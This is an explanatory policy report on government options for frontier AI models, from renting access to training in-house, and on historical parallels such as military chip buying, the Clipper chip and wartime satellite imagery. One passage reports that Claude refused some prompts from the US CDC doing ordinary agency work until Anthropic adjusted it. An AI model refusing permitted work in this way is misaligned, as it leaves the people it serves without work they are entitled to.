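# Can governments build their own frontier AI models, and who sets the safety terms if they cannot?

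## What is a frontier model, and in what ways can a government have one?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. The same model can draft a letter, write software, summarize a legal file and carry out a chain of tasks on a computer. The few companies that train the leading models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are known as frontier labs. Governments and their armed forces use these models too, mostly by paying for access as other customers do. Several governments have also trained their own models, or paid a university or company to do it, usually with narrower aims than matching the frontier labs.

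"Near the best" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois count a model as frontier above 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and so does the bill text in the Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for these thresholds. Developers keep reaching the same ability with less compute. They can also train a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation), and newer models do much of their computing after training, while they answer.

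For a government considering building a frontier model, the speed at which the frontier moves matters more than the legal threshold. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments on acquiring language models, that the big labs replace or retire their versions within months to roughly a year. A government that caught up would soon need a new model to keep up.

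### How a model is made

Developers first gather and clean a huge collection of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run this data through a neural network, which consists of layers of connected units that each do a simple calculation. Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. These strengths are numbers called weights, and the trained model is a very large file containing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

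Next, developers train the model further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalizing others. They test it between rounds until it behaves as they want. Much of what a model will refuse to do comes from this stage. The developers then add software around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and open it to users. Generating each reply, which is called inference, also takes computing power, so a government that has a model still needs chips to run it.

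A model's rules are applied in three ways. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes all three for the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training shapes how the model responds. Safeguards in the surrounding software monitor live use and can sometimes intervene. A usage policy, which is a contract, lists things the customer promises not to do.

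A customer has more control over a model if it holds the weights. When an agency rents access over a network, its text travels to machines that the lab or a cloud company runs, and only the answer comes back. The lab can retrain the model, tighten the filter or close the account. An agency with the weights on its own machines can run the model with no outside connection, drop the filter and train the model further to change its behavior, and nobody can take the weights back. A defense ministry may want that freedom, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same properties as hazards of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download: developers cannot recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and misuse is harder to trace.

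### From renting to owning

Governments can choose among at least six arrangements. The table puts them in rough order of rising control.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model's rules | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access to a hosted model | The lab or its cloud partner | The lab | The lab or the cloud company, at any time |
| Running a vendor's model on government servers | The lab, with a working copy on government machines | The lab, by supplying a new version; the contract limits uses | Nobody remotely; the lab can end the contract or withhold the next version |
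| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | The government, and anyone else who downloads it | The government, for its own copy | Nobody; the developer can stop publishing new versions |
| Paying a company or university to train a model | Whoever the contract names | Whoever holds the weights | The trainer, if it alone holds the weights |
| Training in-house | The government | The government | Nobody, though suppliers can refuse to sell chips |
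| Taking over a lab | The government | The government | Nobody outside, though the staff can leave |

Hosted access is the quickest option to set up and needs almost no hardware. But as Lu and colleagues warn, data leaves the government's networks, and the vendor may raise prices, alter the system's performance or suspend the service without warning. Anthropic, for example, reports that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In a milder case in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

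Security agencies often want the model on a machine that they or an approved contractor control. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, a small fraction of the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that AI labs use for pretraining. A government can therefore own a machine that can run a frontier model but is far too small to train one.

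In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company cannot see the prompts either. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before it goes into use. The usage policy still applies, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. Under this arrangement, the lab can influence the model's behavior only through the training it has already done and through the next version.

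Lu and colleagues describe a variant that gives the government more control. The government licenses a company's base model and does the further training itself, in a secure environment and on its own data.

A government can run an open-weight model day to day without relying on the vendor. Fine-tuning, which means further training to fit a task or an owner's rules, also takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. In figures collected by Lu and colleagues, Switzerland's Apertus, which was pretrained from scratch, took about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). A version of SEA-LION, Singapore's government-funded family of models for Southeast Asian languages, took about 76,000 because the team started from one of Meta's open models. Both models have 70 billion weights, but the chips differed somewhat, so the ratio of about eighty to one is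 approximate.

This gives the government control over its own copy of the model, but not full knowledge of what is in it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open and sovereign AI, notes that developers of open-weight models do not necessarily disclose their raw training data or how they processed it and aligned the model. A Chinese model, for example, may deny the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A government can try to train out such behavior, but it has to find it first. Licenses can also restrict how a model is used. Singapore's team pretrained its first SEA-LION models partly because the license on Meta's first LLaMA model barred commercial use.

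When a government pays someone else to train a model, most of the answers in the table depend on the contract. Lu and colleagues give Apertus as an example of a state-backed model, one that a university, consortium or company trains largely with public money or compute. Researchers trained it on Alps, a publicly funded Swiss supercomputer, and released it openly, so the Swiss state has the weights, as does everyone else. In November 2025, France and Germany instead announced a partnership with the French lab Mistral and the software company SAP to supply AI for public administration. The models belong to Mistral, but the system runs in European data centers and a board of European nationals oversees it, which keeps the machines and the data under European law.

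That example also shows why the table's order is only rough. A ministry that downloads an open model is safer from a cutoff than one that pays for a custom model and leaves the only copy with the company.

An in-house model is trained by a government's own staff or laboratories, and the government owns its weights. This gives the state a say over everything from the training data to which requests the model refuses, but the state still depends on chips, electricity and, above all, people. Lu and colleagues warn that the departure of a single lead architect can set a frontier project back by months or even years.

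The last arrangement carries the same risk, since a state that seized a lab would hold the weights but might lose the staff who know how to train the next model. No Western government has tried it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as moving along a path of "soft" nationalization, in which the state gains influence without ownership. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take shares in leading AI companies. Shares alone would not put the weights on a government server or let officials rewrite a model's rules.

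### Which uses justify more control

Lu and colleagues wrote their framework for officials who must choose among such arrangements, and they decline to name a best one. Some of them helped lead SEA-LION and Apertus, so they have direct experience of building models and some stake in it. They sort the options into buy, hybrid and build. They count adapting an open model as building, and they count state-backed institutes, and even private firms over which the state has enough leverage, as government. Both choices make building look more common than it would if they counted only ministries training models from scratch.

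They expect governments to rely on commercial models for non-sensitive or commodity tasks. They see a case for greater control where the task is critical, high-risk or strategically important, such as keeping a public service running during a cyberattack when the provider is abroad. They also see a reason to build or adapt models for languages that commercial models handle badly. They advise against competing in areas that a few companies already dominate, such as programming and translation, because users are unlikely to switch.

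Legal questions fall somewhere between. A general-purpose model may assume foreign law, but a model from an inexperienced builder can be worse. Lu and colleagues cite New York City's legal chatbot, which cost more than $600,000. The city shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. For legal questions, they suggest buying a model and having it answer from a controlled set of official documents.

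For a government short of money or expertise, they recommend training an open model further rather than pretraining one from scratch. They also suggest buying now while running small training pilots and writing national tests, because skills take years to build and a country that waits will find it harder to catch up. Governments should reconsider the decision if vendor prices jump or open models improve markedly. Whichever route a government takes, they want it to buy from several suppliers.

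This is sensible advice, though it rests mostly on the authors' experience and on published technical reports. The framework has seven dimensions, from sovereignty to cost, but no weights, so two officials could apply it to the same agency and disagree. It also gives little guidance on frontier models. For some of the critical functions where Lu and colleagues favor control, an agency may want the strongest model available, but neither of their main examples aimed that high. Singapore's team concluded that SEA-LION did not need to compete with frontier-scale models, and the Swiss team wanted Apertus to stay within reach of the best open models.

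### Safety terms in both directions

Safety terms are conditions on how someone builds, tests, releases or uses a model. A lab can set them for a government. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits that led to the lawsuit.

A government can also set safety terms for a lab, for instance by requiring a test before release. The EU's AI Act comes close to this. It obliges developers of models with systemic risk to conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. In the US, a federal executive order of June 2026 only invites labs to give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs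 Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

A government that rents its models therefore has to ask whether it can build one good enough to replace them, and whether owning it would change who can set terms for whom. Owning a model would free an agency from a lab's usage policy, but would not by itself give the state power over labs whose models its companies and citizens still use. Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing in December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he did so because he feared that acting alone could restrict British access to overseas models. A British model would ease that fear only if British users accepted it as a substitute, which would depend on how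 close it came to the frontier.

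## How did the newest technology come to be commercial instead of military?

For about two decades after the Second World War, the American armed forces were often the first big customer for new electronics, ahead of civilian buyers. Analysts call moving military technology into civilian products spin-off, and moving civilian technology into military use spin-on. In *Dual-Use Technologies*, a lecture to Japanese engineers, the former IBM chief scientist Branscomb (1990) calls the microwave oven one of the best examples of spin-off. When the war ended, the radar maker Raytheon had 15,000 employees, all on military work that was about to stop. An engineer who tested magnetrons, the tubes that generate microwaves, wondered what else their energy could do. Raytheon sold a few expensive ovens to restaurants, then merged with the refrigerator maker Amana to reach households. The ovens took about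 15 years to turn a profit.

Even a good spin-off, then, took time and deliberate work. In *Dual Use Technology*, Air Force colonel Bailey (1993) calls the classic idea of spin-off flawed because civilian firms seldom pick up military technology unless people work to transfer it.

### How missiles paid for the early chip

The integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon carrying many transistors and their connections, is a much larger case. In the early 1950s military equipment ran on vacuum tubes, and a 1952 study found that tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working properly, according to *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in the chip industry (Slomovic 1988). Each service therefore backed its own program to shrink electronics, and the Army spent $26 million on one of them, mainly at RCA. None of these programs produced the integrated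 circuit. Jack Kilby built the first one at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government money, though he knew the military was interested, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild worked out in 1959 how to make it in quantity.

The government contributed mainly by ordering integrated circuits. Private buyers had doubts about them, and IBM, the largest private customer of every major chip maker, decided against using them in its new 360 series computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, Apollo's computers used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each. Minuteman overtook Apollo as the largest buyer by 1965. The table gives the yearly figures that Slomovic takes from the economist John Tilton.

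| Year | Government share | Shipments to the federal government ($ million) | All US integrated circuit shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

The government's share of the market fell by nearly two-thirds in six years, even though its purchases rose almost thirtyfold, because civilian demand grew much faster. The exact shares are uncertain, since Tilton estimated the government figures for 1962 to 1964, and Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, gives 55 percent for 1965 from another series with the same market total. The government's share falls steeply in both series, and in Mowery's it reaches 10 percent in 1978.

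Military orders helped create the civilian market by pushing down costs. Tilton estimated that each time the total number of chips made doubled, production costs fell by 20 to 30 percent as manufacturers learned to waste less. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in total output, would cut the cost of a chip to between 3 and 11 percent of its starting level. The armed forces paid for the expensive early production. In the middle and late 1950s they were already paying about twice the civilian price for transistors and similar parts.

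Government policy also spread the know-how. To avoid depending on one factory, the military required a chip maker to develop a "second source", another American company that could make a functionally identical part, and the two companies had to share designs and process knowledge. After an antitrust settlement in 1956, AT&T, whose Bell Labs had invented the transistor, licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates.

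Mowery considers defense purchasing at least as important as research funding in shaping the semiconductor industry. In 1959 new firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63 percent of semiconductor sales. European defense ministries gave most of their money to established suppliers.

### How the military lost its hold on chip design

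Once the learning curve had made chips cheap enough for ordinary computers and consumer goods, civilian buyers placed most of the orders, and their purchases, rather than the Pentagon's, paid for further improvements. Manufacturers competed for those buyers with frequent new designs, while weapons programs moved more slowly. *Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992), the Harvard book that set out the standard account of the reversal, described two coupled but largely separate systems of innovation. According to Schmid's summary in *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017), civilian products turned over in one to a handful of years and military ones over decades. Secrecy rules, export controls and special accounting requirements kept the two systems apart. By the 1970s, Mowery reports, chips built to military specifications often performed worse than civilian ones, although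 they could withstand more heat and vibration.

Chip makers also had less and less reason to take military work. According to Slomovic, the armed forces wanted parts that tolerated extreme temperatures and radiation, a strict reliability program, and a supply of the same chip for the whole life of a weapon. Their order sizes were also hard to predict. Designing for computer makers was a better business. The Defense Science Board (1986), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Defense Department's purchases had become relatively insignificant to the semiconductor industry.

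By 2016 the Pentagon was buying a little under 1 percent of the world's chips, in a market worth about $333 billion. Radack, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study*, explain why a customer of that size gets little attention. A new leading-edge factory costs more than $10 billion and stays at the leading edge for only about five years. To recover the investment, its owner typically processes 30,000 to 60,000 silicon wafers a month, or more. Wafers move through the factory in carriers of 25, and one carrier can yield about 100,000 small chips, a very large quantity for most defense programs. Small orders mean extra setup and idle machines, so the factory serves its biggest customers first. The Pentagon can buy what such a factory already makes but has little influence over what it makes next.

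The Pentagon had tried to recover its influence with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program, which ran from 1980 to 1990. Officials budgeted a little over $200 million and spent nearly $900 million. Slomovic, writing before it ended, reports that the program met its early goal of a fivefold improvement over the best laboratory chips of 1979. But by 1988 only one weapon system, the F-111D jet, was receiving the new chips, because program managers did not want to risk expensive and untried parts. Security rules also limited civilian sales, and some contractors argued that only civilian sales volumes would bring the price down. Intel had refused to take part and was preparing its 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

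Mowery says the program failed to meet its objectives. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980–2025* (2025) is more favorable, crediting it with turning American chip makers toward long-term research. But General Electric and Raytheon were paying for similar chips outside the program, so it is hard to separate its effect from what companies were already doing.

Branscomb concluded from this history that a young technology generally suits a government buyer because it has novel functions, small volumes and high costs. Once the technology matures, large civilian markets reward low cost and steady improvement, and the military takes what it needs from them. He did not think this pattern held everywhere. Hughes used the same engineers for military and commercial communications satellites, so knowledge moved easily both ways. Little software knowledge moved in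 either direction, largely because the armed forces insisted on their own programming languages.

### What Japan seemed to prove

American analysts studied Japan as a rival model. Samuels (1994) points out in *Rich Nation, Strong Army* that Japan became a leader in technology with both military and civilian uses while spending very little on defense. In the United States, by contrast, nearly one in three scientists and engineers was doing defense-related research and development at the end of the Cold War. Samuels attributes Japan's success partly to institutions, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Pathways of Technological Diffusion in Japan* that the country never isolated defense production from the general commercial economy.

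Factories again moved along the learning curve, this time by producing for consumer goods instead of missiles. Armed Forces Journal's *Give Take* describes Japanese manufacturers making very large volumes of chips for consumer electronics and graphite fiber for tennis rackets and golf clubs. The experience let them meet military aerospace specifications, often at lower cost.

Vogel (1989), in *Japanese High Technology, Politics, and Power*, describes a case that suggests how far this had gone. The Pentagon made an American defense contractor order a chip-making machine from an American supplier. The supplier could not build it to specification at any price, so the contractor bought from Hitachi, as it had first planned. Vogel concluded that Japan was already a kind of military power, because it could tip the global balance by deciding who received its technology.

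His numbers also show the argument's limits. In 1985 Japan had 51 percent of the advanced economies' electronics exports, and the United States had 20 percent. In aerospace, where American military money still mattered a great deal, the United States had 61 percent and Japan less than 1 percent. Japan's lead in chips also did not last. By the early 1990s American firms were regaining market share, which Mowery attributes largely to the decline of Japanese manufacturers and to new Korean and Taiwanese customers for American equipment.

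### Washington tries to buy commercial

American officials decided that the armed forces should rely more on civilian suppliers, but the services were slow to do so. In the late 1980s Raytheon offered them a ruggedized version of a commercial computer, the VAX, for about 30 percent more than the civilian model. A computer designed for the military might cost ten times as much as its civilian equivalent. Even so, Branscomb said, the product did not do well. Purchasing rules had long put equipment built to military specifications first and commercial products last. Bailey reports that in 1992 Congress reversed that order and set aside $250 million for joint military and civilian technology efforts.

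William Perry, President Clinton's second defense secretary, said that most of the technologies his department depended on, including semiconductors and software, had commercial equivalents (quoted in White, Bell and colleagues, 1996, *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues*). In a June 1994 memorandum, he told the services to state what a product must do or cite commercial standards, and to use detailed military specifications only with a waiver.

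The new rules removed some obstacles for commercial suppliers, but they could not make the Pentagon a large customer again. When Radack and colleagues visited chip companies two decades later, the Pentagon had so far met its needs. The companies said they would serve it if it did not burden their civilian business or demand unusual oversight. They advised it to "look and act like a commercial customer", roughly what Perry had asked for in 1994.

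The Clinton administration launched the more ambitious Technology Reinvestment Project in 1993. Through it, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), would help companies develop products that both the military and civilians would buy. Jay Stowsky of the University of California assessed the project early on in *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Applicants had to form teams that combined defense companies with commercial firms, universities or laboratories. The teams paid at least half the cost and had to show that their product could survive commercially within five years. One project developed a generator for hybrid engines, which would make tanks harder to detect by their heat and make city buses cleaner. Another adapted commercial surgical simulators to train military surgeons on wounds that civilian doctors rarely see.

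Stowsky thought the design worked well. The teams put in an average of $1.33 for every federal dollar, and the awards were nearly free of political favors. He blamed the project's end mainly on politics. Clinton called it "Operation Restore Jobs", though its managers never meant it as a jobs program. Labor groups lost interest when the jobs did not appear. Awards averaged about $5.8 million, too little to win over business, and members of Congress could not steer the money to their districts. Because the money came from the defense budget, officials had to justify each project by its military value, which pushed them toward features that civilian customers did not want. After the 1994 elections, the new Republican Congress required a majority of military representatives on the selection panels. The Pentagon closed the project at the end of fiscal 1996 and replaced it with one that served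 military needs more directly.

Stowsky also noticed that although the government helped companies develop products through the project, no civilian agency promised to buy them at a premium, as NASA and the Air Force's Minuteman program had done with chips. He was writing soon after the project closed, too early to judge which of its products would sell.

### Who pays for research now

Research budgets moved in the same direction as chip sales. In 1960 the federal government paid for roughly two-thirds of American research and development, and defense made up about half of the national total. By about 2020 the federal share had dropped to around a fifth. Branscomb put defense at about 40 percent of the national total in 1987, counting an estimate of companies' own defense research, and Schmid put it at nearly 20 percent around 2014. They may have counted differently, but the drop is too large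 for that to explain it.

The military's share of federal research spending did not shrink in the same way. In 2015 the Pentagon still accounted for 52.4 percent of it, or $73.5 billion, but companies' research spending had grown much faster.

### Testing the reversal

Many writers inferred from this history that modern military technology does little for the rest of the economy. Schmid noted that the evidence was mostly case studies and tested the claim on patents. He took every invention patented between 2006 and 2010 by the 35 organizations that filed the most military patents, including Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy. Of these roughly 17,700 inventions, 2,112 were military. He measured each invention's spread by how often later patents cited it, adjusting for the invention's breadth, the size of its field, the number of countries in which its owner had filed, and the year.

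Military inventions received about 3 percent fewer citations than civilian ones, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Without the American patents, the gap was about 10 percent, still not statistically significant, though the margin of error includes a gap of around a fifth. Schmid also found no sign that patents owned by government agencies spread less than those owned by companies.

This result weakens the claim that military technology stays inside the defense sector. It is weaker evidence about which sector leads. Schmid compared military and civilian inventions from the same defense-heavy organizations, so his sample mostly excluded companies with no significant defense business. He counted citations by later military patents as well as civilian ones. He did not account for cost, and he warns that military patents may well be more expensive to produce. Even if the Pentagon buys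 only 1 percent of the world's chips, it could own patents that other inventors find useful.

A stronger objection is that public money funded the early development of much of the technology that the armed forces now buy. Computing is the clearest example. The Army paid for ENIAC, generally considered the first fully electronic digital computer in the United States, and federal money covered 59 percent of computer-related research at seven leading companies from 1949 to 1959, according to Mowery. The Internet also grew out of federal programs. The economist Vernon Ruttan, whose work Schmid discusses, estimated that without military funding the first web browser would have appeared in 2002 instead of 1990. That date is an educated guess, but it gives a sense of how much he thought the funding mattered. In AI, the Navy's research office funded the perceptron, an early neural network, in the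 1950s, and the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Program funded work on machine intelligence in the 1980s.

Defense purchasing can also stimulate invention in companies that sell mainly to civilians. Draca (2013), in *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?*, studied publicly traded American firms from 1966 to 2003. According to ITIF's *Guns and Butter* (2014), he found that a dollar of defense sales was associated with twice as many patents as a dollar of civilian sales. Other economists disagree about the net effect, including Frank Lichtenberg, who argued that military research bids up the wages of scarce scientists and so displaces civilian work.

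The objection is right about the history, but paying for early research doesn't give a government influence over its suppliers, because it gains no claim on the product that a company builds decades later. Even with chips, the Air Force's influence over Texas Instruments came from its orders, since Kilby had built the first circuit with company money.

### Which parts of the account fit AI

The economics that made the newest technology commercial instead of military apply fairly well to AI. Private investors and civilian customers pay for most frontier development, on a scale few defense programs could match, and labs replace their models quickly. An agency that insisted on a separate line of military models would risk repeating the chip program of the 1980s, with a product that cost more and was out of date by the time anyone used it.

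Branscomb's life cycle fits large language models less well, because they went to the mass market without an early period in which the government bought most of the output. Public money had gone into the research, but there was no large early military buyer like the Minuteman missile program, so officials never had the buying power with AI labs that they had with chip makers in the early 1960s.

Small orders are also less of a problem for AI labs than for chip factories. A chip factory loses money when it interrupts production for a minor customer, but a lab can copy a finished model onto another server for almost nothing, so low volume alone is no reason to turn the Pentagon away. The lab's costs rise when an agency wants a model trained differently from the one everybody else uses.

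A larger difference is that an AI lab keeps some influence over its model after the sale. The circuits in a Minuteman missile kept working regardless of what Texas Instruments later thought about nuclear weapons. A lab can alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Even a copy on the Pentagon's own network still refuses what the lab trained it to refuse, and it becomes outdated unless a newer model replaces it.

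The old remedy of a second source, another company that can make the same part, has no ready equivalent for AI models either. Models from different labs are not interchangeable, so an agency that switches has to retest and rework its systems. A contract could require a lab to deposit its weights with another company, which would protect access to the current version, but that company would still need the lab's data, methods and perhaps its staff to produce the next one.

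The spin-on writers worried mostly about whether the military could get civilian technology in time and at a fair price. They wrote less about suppliers that sell a technology but keep a say in how it is used. Governments had already faced versions of that problem with commercial satellites, encryption, and Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage with AI.

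## What happened in earlier cases when governments depended on private suppliers?

The US Navy had trouble getting private companies to build what it wanted long before civilian technology overtook military technology. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Army ordered so many aircraft that manufacturers took little interest in the Navy's smaller orders, so the Navy decided to build some of its own aircraft.

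### The Naval Aircraft Factory

*Problems of the Naval Aircraft Factory During the War* (Coburn, 1919) lists three purposes for the factory: to secure part of the Navy's aircraft supply, to do experimental work, and to learn what aircraft cost so that officials could deal with private manufacturers. Coburn was the naval officer who first managed the factory.

Builders broke ground on the Navy's aircraft factory at the Philadelphia Navy Yard in August 1917 and finished it 110 days later. Its first flying boat flew the following March. Very few of the workers had built an aircraft before, but by the end of the war the factory had about 3,600 employees and had produced 183 large patrol flying boats, using parts from furniture makers and other outside firms. In the first order of 50, the last 20 boats cost on average less than half as much as the first ten, which gave the Navy its own evidence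 of how quickly costs fell with practice.

The factory still relied on private companies for know-how. It built its first boats from Curtiss company drawings that left out details Curtiss's experienced workers did not need, so the factory's engineers spent about two months redoing the drawings.

After the war, military orders collapsed and civilians bought almost no aircraft. The manufacturers blamed the factory for part of their trouble and wanted the government to stop competing with them (Trimble, 1986, *The Naval Aircraft Factory, the American Aviation Industry, and Government Competition, 1919–1928*). The Navy largely gave way and limited the factory to experiments and repairs, but kept enough production to check prices. When the Navy ordered 34 TS-1 fighters from Curtiss in the early 1920s, the factory built another five to make sure Curtiss was not overcharging, according to History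 of War.

Congress went much further in *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1934), which required government plants to build at least 10 percent of new naval aircraft and engines. It also let the president move work to those plants if bidders colluded, or if the only possible supplier charged more than its costs plus a reasonable profit. Contractors had to hand over any profit above 10 percent of the contract price and open their books to inspectors.

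The 10 percent quota lasted about three months. Roosevelt suspended it in June 1934 with *Executive Order 6768* because the government's plants could not meet it, and required them to build only about 12 medium-sized aircraft a year. In 1940 the U.S. Congress added that the quota must not delay purchases while the government's plants were running at full capacity.

Private manufacturers kept nearly all the business, and competition with them was one reason the government closed the factory after the Second World War, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Construction begins on Naval Aircraft Factory*. The Navy never needed the factory to replace the manufacturers, because building a few aircraft a year was enough to show officials what a fair price was. Trimble also cites anecdotal evidence that private suppliers cut their engine prices substantially once the factory began making engines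 in the 1930s. He relies on an undated manuscript in the Navy's files, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The Clipper chip

In the mid-twentieth century, governments had a near monopoly on strong encryption. By the early 1990s, companies were building it into ordinary products. Police and intelligence agencies could still intercept a call, but whether they could understand it depended on the encryption the manufacturer had built into the telephone.

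In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a device that encrypted calls between two ordinary telephones. Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The White House announced the chip on April 16, 1993.

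The chip was meant to give users strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold one share of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent out a copy of the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could collect the two shares, rebuild the chip's key, decrypt the key for the call and listen. Having a third party hold a copy of a key is called key escrow.

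The government could not order companies to adopt the Clipper chip, since Americans were free to make and sell strong encryption at home. But the law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department license to export it, and officials made clear that they would not license products they could not break. Many manufacturers did not want to make separate versions for domestic and foreign sale, so they sold only the weaker one. Products with a Clipper chip, by contrast, could be exported. The government also agreed to buy a large number of AT&T's devices, at more than $1,000 each, if the company switched to Clipper. AT&T switched and recalled its original model.

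No company other than AT&T made a full product based on the system. The government was the only major customer for AT&T's device, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to the notes to a photograph of one, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

The design also had a flaw. The chip checked the locked copy of the key with a code only 16 bits long, so by trying about 65,000 possibilities, a user could find a fake copy that the chip would accept. The user could then use the encryption without leaving the government a way in. The NSA had some of the best cryptographers in the world, but Blaze, an outside researcher, found the flaw using a sample card.

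Meanwhile the export rules were becoming less effective. Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread around the world despite them. Customs officials began investigating its export in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. That year, in a suit brought by Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge ruled that computer code counted as speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. Another plaintiff, Phil Karn, lost his suit to export a disk of encryption code copied from a book that had already sold more than 1,500 copies abroad.

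Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, asked participants why the government gave up on key escrow around the end of 1997. They concluded that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that key escrow would hold back American technology companies abroad. They also considered the spread of free encryption, the court cases, and the lack of support in Congress. Roughly a dozen of the 55 people they approached agreed to an interview, and they caution that some may have been defending their own roles.

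Their explanation fits the government's position. The export rules let it credibly threaten any single company, but carrying out the threat cost the United States sales while the same administration was promoting the Internet as a source of economic growth. Foreign customers could buy from someone else or download PGP, and the companies got what they wanted.

### Satellite images of Afghanistan

Space Imaging, an American company, launched the Ikonos satellite in 1999 and sold pictures sharp enough to show objects about a meter across. In return for permission, it accepted "shutter control", which let the government censor the images in wartime, as UPI (2001) reported.

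When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to all the images the Ikonos satellite collected over the area instead of using shutter control. It paid $1,912,500 a month, according to Aviation Week's *Shutter Control*. The contract took effect on October 7 and was renewable monthly. In November the Pentagon extended it, which kept the images from the public until at least January 5, 2002.

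The government probably bought the pictures because using its legal power would have put that power before a judge. News organizations argued that shutter control was prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication in advance. The Supreme Court has almost always found prior restraint unconstitutional. The Radio-Television News Directors Association had promised to sue the first time officials used shutter control, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, but a purchase gave it nothing to challenge. Space Imaging's spokesman told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the government needed more capacity and bought it. Both explanations may be true, since the Pentagon also used the pictures.

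France was more direct and, according to FlightGlobal, banned the company Spot Image from selling any pictures of Afghanistan, though the company's pictures had a far lower resolution of 10 meters.

The American purchase worked because there was only one company to pay. Patterson (2001) reported in *For Their Eyes Only* that nobody else was selling images that sharp. The Pentagon was also in a comfortable position because its own classified satellites could see details of roughly ten centimeters. Space Imaging was struggling financially and had little reason to refuse. It also gained a lasting customer, later winning a contract for images from around the world worth at least $120 million over the first three years, according to SpaceNews. The news organizations lost out because they had no opportunity to use their strong legal argument.

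The price, about $23 million a year at the monthly rate, was modest for a war because the Pentagon was buying one satellite's output over one region. A similar deal for an AI model would be much more expensive. A lab can sell the same model to millions of customers at once, so a government that wanted exclusive use would have to pay the lab to give up all those customers.

### Starlink and Starshield

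SpaceX's Starlink network provides Internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. Ukraine's civilians and armed forces have depended on it since the start of the full-scale war in 2022. At first, private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency paid for the service. In October 2022 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the company could not fund the service indefinitely and put the cost at $20 million a month, according to The Daily Star's *SpaceX's Starlink wins Pentagon contract for satellite services to Ukraine*.

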